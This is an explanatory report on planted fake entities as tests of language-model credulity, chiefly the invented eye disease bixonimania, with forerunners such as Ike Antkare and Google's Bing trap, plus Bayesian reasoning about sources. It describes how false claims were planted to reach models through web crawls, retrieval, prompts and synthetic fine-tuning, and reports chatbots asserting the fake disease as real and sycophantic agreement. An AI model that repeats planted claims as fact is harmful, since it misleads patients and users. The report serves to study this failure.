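# Planted fake entities as tests of language model credulity

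## What a planted fake entity is and what it tests

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a disease called bixonimania and put blog posts and mock research papers about it online to see whether it would turn up in AI chatbots' answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recounts telling a chatbot that her eyelids were red and asking what it could be. The chatbot went through conjunctivitis and allergies, which she ruled out, then asked whether she had been spending time in front of a screen. She said she had, and after several other suggestions the chatbot suggested bixonimania.

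A planted fake entity is a made-up thing, such as a disease, drug, paper, brand or term, that somebody has placed where a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) will process it. Bixonimania is one example. Researchers, journalists, marketers and forum users have planted such entities and recorded whether models repeat them as real.

A planted fake entity is useful as a test because its inventor knows the right answer and can know every source. If a model describes a disease with an invented name, any detail that matches the planted text came from that text or from something that copied it. A model's answer about a disputed diet, by contrast, draws on thousands of pages for and against the diet, and nobody can work out which of them influenced it.

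This only works if the name is new. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used made-up people, companies and places, and reports that a web search for each one found no matches. Cities from novels and films are unsuitable because models have probably seen them in training. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional things from newly invented ones for that reason. A name can also stop being new. After a peer-reviewed article cited the bixonimania papers, a chatbot could find the disease in a source that its inventor had not written. The disease's existence was still a single-source claim, meaning one that traces back to a single origin however many pages repeat it, but nobody could tell that from the article alone.

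What the tests look for is credulity, which here means treating a claim as established when its source does not justify that much belief. The source is part of the definition. A model that describes bixonimania, and adds that it has found the name only in unreviewed papers from a university it cannot trace, has done nothing wrong. A model that lists it beside conjunctivitis without comment has. The difference lies in attention to provenance: who published a claim, where, when and on what evidence. (How much belief a lone source does deserve is a question that probability theory can answer, at least roughly.)

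Planted fakes can reveal false acceptance, which is treating a fake entity as real, but not false rejection, which is treating a real entity as fake or nonexistent. A model could score perfectly on every planted fake by rejecting any entity it had not heard of. A test made up only of fakes therefore cannot distinguish this blanket scepticism from the more desirable provenance-sensitive scepticism, in which doubt varies with the quality and independence of a claim's sources.

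### Three routes into an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. Whatever the model has learned about the world is stored in the weights. Osmanovic Thunström planted her fakes with this training in mind. She knew that developers rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's regularly updated archive of the web, so she put the fakes where Common Crawl would collect them.

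A fake entity can reach a model through its weights, through retrieval or through the prompt. The weights come from training, which stops at some date, so developers often add retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents for the model to read before it answers. The prompt is the text that the user types or pastes in. The same sentence in an answer means something different depending on which way the fake arrived.

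If a model repeats a fake from its weights, the planted text got past the developer's filters and there was enough of it for the model to learn. How much is enough depends on the model. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with a fairly small model, of 1.3 billion weights, whose training books contained fictitious passages. The researchers could detect longer passages that were repeated many times, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result suggests that a single page may have very little effect, although larger models memorise more, and memorising a passage is not the same as asserting what it claims. A model that repeats a claim from its weights usually has no page to consult and no record of who wrote it, so the repetition is better evidence of what models absorb in training than of how they judge a source in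 front of them.

A model's answer to a direct question about a planted falsehood is a limited guide to what the model will do. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities and compared them with models trained on truthful ones. When asked directly, the misled models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In a card game where the choice should have followed from the same fact, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

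When a model retrieves a page, it can often see the page's address, publisher and perhaps its date, so presenting the page's claim as settled is a more direct failure to weigh the evidence. But when the model repeats a false claim, the error may come from the search system that ranked the page or the model that passed it on, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Planted fakes also create a data void, a search topic on which almost nothing exists, so one page can dominate the answer. A journalist's hoax about hot-dog eating reached AI search tools this way.

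A fake entity in the user's own prompt gives the weakest evidence of belief, because the model may simply be working with what the user gave it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a model that would believe any false fact they put in its prompt, so they measured how far ordinary prompting falls short. They count a model as believing a fact if it acts on the fact and does not point to the prompt as its source. They put false facts in the standing instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When it went along with a fact, it nearly always said where the fact had come from, and its belief rate on simple questions was 9%.

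The comparison used 25 further versions of the model, each given extra training on 10,000 generated documents that all asserted one invented fact, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. These versions used the fact as background knowledge, and they maintained it better when a user pushed back than the original model did when the fact was only in its prompt. A probe of internal activity also found a difference. It detected words like "false" and "wrong" in the original model when the invented fact was in the prompt, but largely not in a model trained on that fact. A model can apparently repeat a falsehood from its prompt while representing it internally as false, by this measure at least. A high rate of repetition in a prompt experiment should therefore not be used to predict the effect of the same claim in training data, or vice versa.

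The way a false claim is presented can change whether a model accepts it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item, allowed it to abstain, and planted a wrong code. When the code appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, the model adopted it in none of 22 usable trials. When the code appeared in a record that looked like a lookup result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record had ten extra fields, one of which marked it as unchecked. A rerun of the plain lookup four days later gave an adoption rate of 7 in 24. When Bronder announced the records in advance and told the model to inspect them, it adopted the code in 60 of 60 trials with ordinary text and 57 of 60 with the lookup. In a separate run with a working tool for checking the code, the model used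 the tool every time and adopted none of 96 false codes. These results cover only one model on one toy task, but any one of them alone would give a badly wrong idea of how credulous Claude Opus 5 is.

Case reports on commercial chatbots are hard to interpret because a chatbot could have picked up the fake disease from either crawled training text or live internet access. Osmanovic Thunström named both routes, and a transcript seldom shows which one was responsible. The Repair depends on the route, since a search company can drop a page from its index, but a claim in the model's weights stays until somebody changes them.

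### Credulity, hallucination and sycophancy

Two other faults produce similar-looking answers. One is hallucination, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) defines as fluent content that is false or nonsensical. This report calls an error credulity when the model places too much trust in a false source, and hallucination when there is no source.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured hallucination in isolation, using 62,411 made-up terms and names that nobody had planted anywhere. Jung and Gonen spliced together pieces of real expressions ("enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule chemistry") and discarded every result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so any description of one counts as a hallucination. Six small open models went wrong 33.4% of the time when asked what an expression means and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. The first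 question presupposes that the expression exists, and the models tended to accept that. Error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

Some models will describe an invented term they have never read about, so a description is evidence that a model drew on the planted page only if the tester asked the same question before planting it, or if the answer contains details found only on that page. Bixonimania meets the second condition, since it is very hard to see how a model would guess that name.

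Credulity can also be confused with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Irresponsible Counselors* attributes sycophancy to training on human ratings, where agreement is more likely to be rewarded. The two are hard to separate mainly when the false claim reaches the model through the prompt. A user who writes that a doctor has diagnosed bixonimania gives the model both a bad source and a reason to agree. Osmanovic Thunström's conversation avoids this problem because, by her account, she gave only symptoms and the chatbot supplied the name. A tester can also avoid it by putting the claim in a document and having the user either express no opinion about it or doubt it openly.

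The literature does not always separate these faults. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classifies sycophancy as a form of hallucination. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that the two are formally the same problem, in which the model pursues a stand-in for the real goal because it cannot tell them apart. Sycophancy substitutes agreement for honesty, and hallucination substitutes fluency for accuracy. Credulity would fit that pattern easily, with the look of a scholarly paper standing in for its reliability. This may well be right about where the faults come from, but it does not help identify which one produced a given answer. The fixes differ, since better handling of sources will not help a model that makes things up without any.

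Behaviors that share the label "sycophancy" may not share a mechanism. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions, and reports that a Gemma model represents the two in a fairly unified way while a Llama model keeps them more distinct. Only sycophancy about facts can be mistaken for credulity about a planted fake entity.

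### Forerunners

Editors of reference books planted fake entities to detect copying long before language models existed. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* has a fake entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer of rural mailboxes, who died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. In a 2005 *New Yorker* article, excerpted in Language Hat's *Esquivalience, or Releasing Giant Turtles*, one of the editors explained that if a competitor copied the entry, they would know it had been stolen. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* did the same in 2001 with "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. *Esquivalence and Other Mountweazels* (2005) reproduces the entry, including its invented date and tentative French etymology. The word later appeared on Dictionary.com, credited to another dictionary.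 Because the editors invented these entries, their appearance elsewhere is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show whether the copyist believed them or never looked at them.

Google used the same idea to test whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using Google's results, as its engineers suspected. In December 2010 they made up about 100 queries that nobody would type and forced an unrelated page to the top of Google's results for each. The page for "hiybbprqag" was about theatre seating in Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft*. About 20 engineers then ran the queries at home, in Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar on, and clicked the planted results. Within two weeks, some of the same pages came up on Bing. Search Engine Land's *Google* puts the number at seven to nine of the 100, and Google could not explain why the rest had failed.

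The test was convincing evidence that users' clicks on Google fed into Bing's rankings, but it was less clear what this implied about ordinary searches. At a public discussion in February 2011, covered in eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Execs Tussle over Bing Accusations* (2011), Google's Matt Cutts compared the trap to a map maker's fake street. Harry Shum of Microsoft had already called it a stunt that produced "extreme outliers", writing that Bing used over 1,000 signals and that clicks were a small part. Search Engine Land's explanation was that Bing relied on Google's ranking when it had little other information, and for a nonsense word it had none. Cutts replied that the overlap also appeared in popular queries. Shum's objection applies to nearly every planted fake since, because an invented entity shows how a system behaves when it has only one source, and a separate test is needed to show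 how it behaves with many.

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, invented a scientist called Ike Antkare (pronounced "I can't care") and supplied the many sources for him himself. He described the method in a paper published under Antkare's name, *Ike Antkare one of the great stars in the scientific firmament* (Antkare, 2010). He used a modified version of SCIgen, a program that writes nonsense computer-science papers, to produce 100 articles, each of which cited all 100. Google Scholar, Google's index of academic work, included only papers that cited something already in the index, so Labbé added one more document that cited real papers and had the 100 articles cite it.

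Antkare soon had an h-index of 94, meaning that 94 of his papers had at least 94 citations each. By one tool's count, he was the 21st most highly cited scientist, ahead of Einstein, who was 36th with 84. The experiment tested whether a citation count depends on who is citing. It did not, so a hundred papers from one person counted as a hundred separate endorsements.

In *Trends in Gaming Indicators*, Labbé (2018) notes that analyzing the citation network could expose a set of papers that all cite one another. He also describes a Spanish team that repeated the trick, raising its h-index with fake citations to its own work. Fifteen years after Antkare, Richardson (2025) found that Google Scholar still appeared to have done nothing to stop such manipulation, and that a seller in a WhatsApp group was offering to raise customers' scores.

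## How much belief one source deserves

A model is credulous only if it believes a source more than it should, so testers need some standard for how much belief a source deserves. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, supplies one. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

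odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it was equally likely either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American death statistics. Of the people who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived the year. Learning that somebody was 75 or older multiplies the odds that they died by about ten. Those odds were so low that the probability only rises from 0.9% to 8.2%.

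### Believing one preprint

Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 papers naming a new medical condition are honest and the other is a hoax. Suppose also that the condition in an honest paper is always real, although in practice honest researchers make mistakes. A reader who knows only that a paper names a new condition should then put the odds that it exists at 99 to 1. So it can be reasonable to believe an ordinary preprint (a paper posted before peer review), even if nobody else has mentioned the condition.

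Suppose the paper contains the sentence "this entire paper is made up", which appears in half of hoax papers and in one honest paper in 10,000, perhaps because it quotes a hoax. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000, in favour of a hoax. The odds of a hoax were 1 to 99, so they become 5,000 to 99, or about 50 to 1. A reader who was 99% confident that the condition was real should now be 98% confident that it is fake. Even if the sentence were ten times as common in honest papers, the odds would still be 5 to 1 that the paper was a hoax. The bixonimania papers contained clues of this kind, so repeating their claims as fact is hard to defend.

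The starting odds are easier to dispute because they depend on which papers the reader compares this one with. If half of all papers from untraceable universities were hoaxes, such a paper would start with even odds of being a hoax.

An unfamiliar name doesn't lower the starting odds of 99 to 1, even though almost no string of letters is the name of a disease. A hoaxer had just as many strings to choose from, so the improbability of this particular name cancels out of the ratio, and the odds depend only on the proportion of honest papers. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes the general point with a fair lottery, in which a witness who reports the winning number loses no credibility, although any given number was very unlikely to win. Blanket scepticism therefore gives too much weight to unfamiliarity, which alone is weak evidence that an entity is fake.

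### Hume's doubt and Reid's trust

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, held that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that they are usually right. He argued that we should trust them less when they are few, when they contradict each other, when they have "an interest in what they affirm", or when the event they report is unusual. In his view, testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. A natural reading in terms of odds is that the likelihood ratio must outweigh the odds against the event. Millican (2025) notes in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that both the interpretation and the force of the argument remain controversial. But a new disease is far less improbable than a miracle, since doctors often name new ones.

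Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", even though he was wrong, because nothing in a hot climate suggests that water can suddenly turn solid, and only very strong testimony should have persuaded him. Someone who reasons well from limited evidence will sometimes reject a real thing and sometimes accept a fake, so one mistake is poor evidence of a bad method. A tester therefore needs many cases and has to score both kinds of error together.

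Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they are told (quoted in Diller, 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). He thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He called the tendency to believe others the "principle of credulity", without meaning it as a criticism, and said it is unlimited in children until they come across deceit. Diller restates the principle as a rule that people should accept what others assert unless something they have learned gives them a reason not to. Diller adds that computer models of testimony, which date back to the 1960s, have one part that takes in information and another that tests beliefs and removes false ones. The second part is necessary because nobody can avoid picking up some false beliefs from others.

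Philosophers still disagree about what justifies trust in testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a dispute between reductionists, who think this trust needs support from perception, memory and inference, and anti-reductionists, who think it can stand on its own. The two camps would disagree about a preprint from a source with no known record, but they would have little to disagree about once the preprint's author had written that it was made up.

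### Why copies add nothing

Suppose the odds of a claim start at 1 to 20, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 supports it. The odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. If the second report merely copies the first, the probability stays at 33%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, showed that a blind follower's agreement adds no evidence, using the example of a guru with slavish followers. The likelihood ratio of two agreeing reports is the ratio of the first report alone, multiplied by a second factor. That factor is the probability that the second source would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would agree if the claim were false. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the factor is 1. It is also 1 for someone who repeats 40% of what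 the guru says without regard to whether it is true, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1. Even a thousand such followers therefore add no evidence. The mutual endorsements among the hundred papers by Ike Antkare, an invented scientist, were equally uninformative.

A second source adds weight only if it is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The source may have reached the claim separately, for example by running its own experiment, or it may have examined the first source's reasons closely enough that it could have rejected them. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument does not hold in general and that the formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses Jennifer Lackey's objection that a student who copies a neighbour's exam answer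 may have double-checked it first, or at least made sure that the neighbour was good at logic. In that case the copied answer gives an onlooker some evidence that it is correct.

Barnett proposes asking whether the onlooker could have predicted the agreement. If it was certain in advance, two opinions count for no more than one. This test handles Lackey's examples well, because a student who checks might have refused to copy. But unpredictable agreement can still be worthless, as when a follower repeats 40% of the guru's claims at random. When a journal article cites a fake disease, the weight its citation deserves depends on how much less often the journal cites fakes than real findings. If the journal cites papers on real conditions twice as often as papers on fake ones, its citation doubles the odds that the disease is real. If its authors and reviewers never open the papers it cites,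 the citation adds no evidence, and a reader usually can't tell which kind of journal it is.

Sources can also depend on one another without copying. Barnett imagines one person who determines the sex of chickens from their head movements and millions who do it from their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. Websites that draw on the same database or press release are in much the same position, even if their writers have never seen one another's pages.

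Agreement between independent sources can be very strong evidence, especially when they agree on something odd. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, examine what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses is more believable than a plausible one. A simple model of partly reliable witnesses produces the effect. Suppose each witness to a crime has a 50% chance of knowing the culprit and naming them truthfully, and otherwise picks a suspect at random. Before anyone speaks, all suspects are equally likely to be guilty. The table gives the probability that the named suspect is guilty.

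| Number of suspects | One witness names them | Two independent witnesses name them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | about 50% | 99% |

A single accusation is less convincing when there are 100 suspects than when there are three. But two matching accusations are more convincing with 100 suspects, because two people guessing at random would rarely pick the same name.

This reasoning can mislead when applied to the name of a disease. Two research teams that discovered a disease separately would almost certainly give it different names, so pages that all use the word "bixonimania" almost certainly got it from the same place. They could still be independent evidence that the disease exists if each described its own patients. Otherwise, a reader should count them as one source.

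### Authors with something to gain

A report is weaker evidence when its author has a stake in the claim, because the author would be nearly as likely to make the claim if it were false. A company would probably call its own product the best in the world whatever the product was like, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose that half the drugs in each group were good and that good drugs never got an unfavourable report. Then 24% of the bad drugs in the nonprofit studies must also have avoided one, so a report that is not unfavourable has a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favour of the drug being good. In the company studies, 90% of the bad drugs must have avoided one, and the ratio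 is only 1.1. These assumptions are probably too harsh on the companies, which may have chosen more promising drugs to study. Still, a reader who treated both kinds of report alike would be making a large mistake. A statement against the author's interest is stronger evidence, because the author has less reason to make it if it is false.

### When only one source exists

Readers normally deal with a weak source by looking for others. That fails in a data void, a term coined by Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft, because there are hardly any others to find. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a small part of Texas with roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that websites generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that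 it would be relatively easy to get a new page onto that first page. Few people look past it. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to a second page of results.

Some people create data voids by inventing a term and publishing pages about it before anyone else searches for it. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes people who built an "ecology" of material around new terms instead of sending readers to a single website. Planting a fake entity creates a void in the same way.

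How suspicious a reader should be of a lone source depends on how many sources there ought to be. A common disease that doctors have supposedly treated for decades should appear in many. If only one in 1,000 real diseases of that sort had a single page about it, compared with nine in ten fakes, finding only one page would have a likelihood ratio of 900 in favour of a fake. That would turn starting odds of 99 to 1 that the disease is real into odds of about 9 to 1 that it isn't. A condition that researchers say they identified last month would be expected to have only one source. If eight in ten real conditions that new had a single source, and the rate for fakes were still nine in ten, the odds that it is real would drop only from 99 to 1 to 88 to 1. These figures are invented too, but the difference between them is a good reason to check a claim's date before treating a lack of confirmation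 as strong evidence against it.

Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does not fix a data void, because new ones can easily replace them. They recommend making sure that good material exists for the terms people might exploit. That is difficult with a planted fake, because nobody has a reason to write about it until it becomes known.

### Reporting a claim and asserting it

How strongly to believe a claim is a separate question from how to state it. "One preprint reports X" is true if the preprint reports X, even if X isn't real, whereas "X is a condition" is true only if X is real and also suggests that the speaker has good grounds for saying it. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* explains that people tend to follow norms requiring knowledge or evidence for what they assert, so an assertion is itself evidence that the speaker has some evidence. A user who sees an invented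 disease listed beside conjunctivitis will naturally assume that the two have similar support.

At odds of 99 to 1 that a condition is real, believing in it is reasonable, but if a chatbot flatly asserts that a hundred such conditions exist, on average one will be fake. Naming the source takes only a few words and lets readers apply their own odds. It also lets them notice when the next page they find relies on the same preprint. But attribution can mislead if it leaves out what the speaker knows about the source. For example, "one preprint reports X" is misleading if the speaker knows that the preprint's author admits in it that X is made up.

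Attribution is also easy to lose. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link him to the left-wing movement Antifa. Golebiewski and boyd report that Newsweek ran a headline calling Antifa responsible for the murders, which ended with "According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut the headline off after the word "Murders", so readers saw the accusation without its source. A model that drops "one preprint reports" from its answer also presents a claim without its source. If somebody publishes that answer, the next reader may mistake it for a second, independent source.

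## Bixonimania, the invented eye disease

Osmanovic Thunström invented bixonimania as a teaching aid. She told Scientific American that she had been lecturing on how developers build language models, mostly to medical and psychology students, and that few of them understood the process. She wanted an example they could follow from the first loose mention of a condition to its acceptance by chatbots as a real disease. The chatbots' first answers about bixonimania almost certainly came from live web search. When the story became news in April 2026, some of the coverage blamed the data that AI companies train their models on, but the dates don't support that explanation for the first answers.

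### The hoax and its clues

Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. The name was the first clue that the disease was invented, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. A doctor would notice this, but a patient probably would not.

Osmanovic Thunström's theory was that models treat universities as highly credible sources and people as more credible than companies, so she made up a university and a researcher. Google Translate renders the researcher's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". His photograph was AI-generated, according to N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026). His employer, Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, does not exist, and neither does the city. She thought mentions in several kinds of source would make the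 disease more convincing, so she also wrote about it herself on Medium, a blogging site.

Two preprints followed. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". The paper credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". In the acknowledgments, the supposed authors thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise.

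The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Some of them have Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, although the scale has only six types, numbered I to VI. The abstract describes fifty participants divided between two groups, but a table lists fifty in each. Both preprints give the wavelength of "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. It is hard to tell which of these errors were deliberate, but a careful reader would have noticed some of them.

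A less obvious trick is in the reference lists, which include papers dated 2022 and 2023 with bixonimania in the title. She had not yet invented the disease then, so those papers cannot exist. Like the hundred papers by Ike Antkare, they make it look as if others had already worked on the subject.

Where a clue appears matters as much as how blatant it is. Apart from the wavelengths, the first preprint's abstract reads like any other medical abstract. The admission that the paper is made up comes in the results section. Search software often gives a model extracts from documents instead of the full text, so a chatbot could have used this preprint without receiving the admission. The second preprint is easier to recognize as fake, because its title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design" and its abstract mentions skin types Q and Z.

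To limit the harm, Osmanovic Thunström discussed the plan with physicians and patients. The disease she chose is rare and mild, and according to the first preprint, most people recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone who believed this would lose little more than the price of the glasses, unless they had a different condition. The same preprint claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, so a reader with an eye infection might have blamed their screen and put off seeing a doctor.

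### What the dates rule out

The dates of the Medium posts and the chatbots' answers come from Chris Stokel-Walker's report for Nature, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (2026). Most of the other dates come from the preprint server and the journal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Osmanovic Thunström writes about bixonimania on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe it as a real condition |
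| 15 April 2024 | The preprint server receives the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity, an AI search engine, says it affects one person in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
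| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

Copilot and Gemini described the disease two days before the server received the first preprint and 13 days before anybody could read it there, so the preprints cannot explain those answers. The jokes about Starfleet Academy, which feature in many retellings of the story, were not yet online, so the chatbots did not overlook them. The chatbots could find only a blog. A blog is a poor reason to tell somebody that a disease exists, but relying on one is a different mistake from believing a paper whose authors admit to making it up.

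The blog posts had been online for only 29 days. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so a post from mid-March is very unlikely to have influenced the weights of a chatbot in use in mid-April. The case for retrieval is even stronger with Perplexity. It gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, a number Osmanovic Thunström had made up, the day after a preprint with that figure in its abstract went online. The figure might have come from Medium instead, where one post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?".

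The wording of the other answers is less conclusive. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes Copilot's reply that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model that had never come across the word could have produced. Gemini answered that excessive exposure to blue light causes the disease. Nothing in the name suggests blue light, so if the user asked only about bixonimania, that detail must have come from the planted text. The name itself must have come from there if the user asked about eyelids and blue light without mentioning it. The answer could have been a guess only if the question included both the name and blue light.

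Osmanovic Thunström's explanation covers both training and live web access. She had expected the preprints to fail and thought there were too few blog posts for chatbots to pick up even the name. But she "noticed immediately" that chatbots had picked up both the preprints and the posts, and she concluded that there was no filter.

Her expectation was reasonable for training. With retrieval, however, the invented name had created a data void, so a search for it could return almost nothing except her own posts. The answers from April 2024 are good evidence that search-connected chatbots would repeat an unsupported page, but they provide very little evidence about how developers filter training data.

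Other accounts go further than she does. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in an AI incident database, attributes the false answers to the models' "training data and response generation processes". A label on the entry marks this text as AI-generated. AI Central's *Bixonimania* similarly describes training pipelines taking in the preprints alongside real medical literature.

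Models may have learned the claims about bixonimania in training later. The second preprint stayed online for 23 months, so a crawler had plenty of time to collect it, and an admission that a text is false does not reliably stop a model from learning its claims.

### What the questions gave away

The chatbots were asked several kinds of question, which are not equally good tests. According to Smithsonian magazine, some answers came from questions that named bixonimania and others from questions about eyelid discolouration caused by blue light. Using the name presupposes that the disease exists. The blue light questions still include the supposed cause, which brings the search very close to the planted pages.

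A conversation about symptoms alone is the closest test to what a patient might do, and the one in which a model is least likely to name a fake disease. When Osmanovic Thunström asked about her red eyelids, bixonimania came up late, after she had mentioned thinking about buying blue-light glasses. That is still a bad result, since a model shouldn't suggest a disease that doesn't exist, even after ruling out other causes. But somebody who reported only sore eyes would probably have heard about conjunctivitis and allergies, and ended the conversation before bixonimania came up.

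By early 2026, chatbots were giving inconsistent answers about bixonimania. Tangermann reported in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT's answer changed within days. Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* includes screenshots, taken by Osmanovic Thunström, in which Copilot and Gemini still called the disease a recently described condition.

Some of this variation can come from how the question is worded. Asking "Is bixonimania real?" instead of "What is bixonimania?" raises the possibility that the disease is fake, and the small models that Jung and Gonen tested did better on questions of the first kind. But that wording is of little use to patients, because someone who has just learned the name from a chatbot has no particular reason to doubt that the disease exists.

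Nobody knows how many people received the false diagnosis. In May 2026 a widely shared thread put the number at 40 million. AI Central traced that figure to OpenAI's estimate of how many people turn to ChatGPT for health information each day. Nurse.org claimed in the headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* that ChatGPT diagnosed it "to thousands". Counting the cases would require the chatbot companies' conversation records. The published answers were given to people who were testing the chatbots, and Osmanovic Thunström does not mention any misled patients in her interview.

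### The paper that cited it

In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 people with dark circles around their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. One sentence in the discussion mentions bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and describes research on the mechanism as underway, although the preprint had described such research only as "warranted".

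The source was the second preprint. The reference list gives its full title, including "r-BS design", so a careful reader could have become suspicious without opening the preprint.

Bixonimania was attractive to cite because Banchhor and colleagues argued that screens contribute to dark circles, and the disease was supposedly caused by light from screens. Their patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, those with moderate ones 5.3 hours and those with severe ones 6.6 hours. The disease was a poor fit in other respects, since bixonimania is pink and nearly all of their patients had brown or brownish-black pigmentation.

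Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers cite such papers because they let AI tools compile their references and never look at the sources. That may have happened here, but nothing in the paper shows it. A person who searched for blue light and dark circles and read only the preprint's abstract would have written the same sentence.

*Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months after publishing it, after *Nature* contacted the journal. According to the retraction notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors no longer had confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work" because of "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The notice does not identify the other two. One may be a review of the concept of stress, which the paper cites for a claim about Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder.

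The notice also records that Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the retraction, but not why. They could argue that none of their measurements depended on bixonimania and that a correction could have removed the sentence. The journal's position is also defensible. Readers cannot check the 250 examinations themselves and must rely on the care of the people who carried them out, and a reference that nobody seems to have read is a reason to doubt that care.

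Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat bixonimania as more real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, and experiments have found that models are more likely to accept a claim when it appears in clinical-looking text. But nobody asked the chatbots the same questions just before and just after November 2024, so the size of the effect is unknown.

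Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint three days after Nature's report. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (2026), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", a fact already stated in the preprint's original text.

### References that nobody can have read

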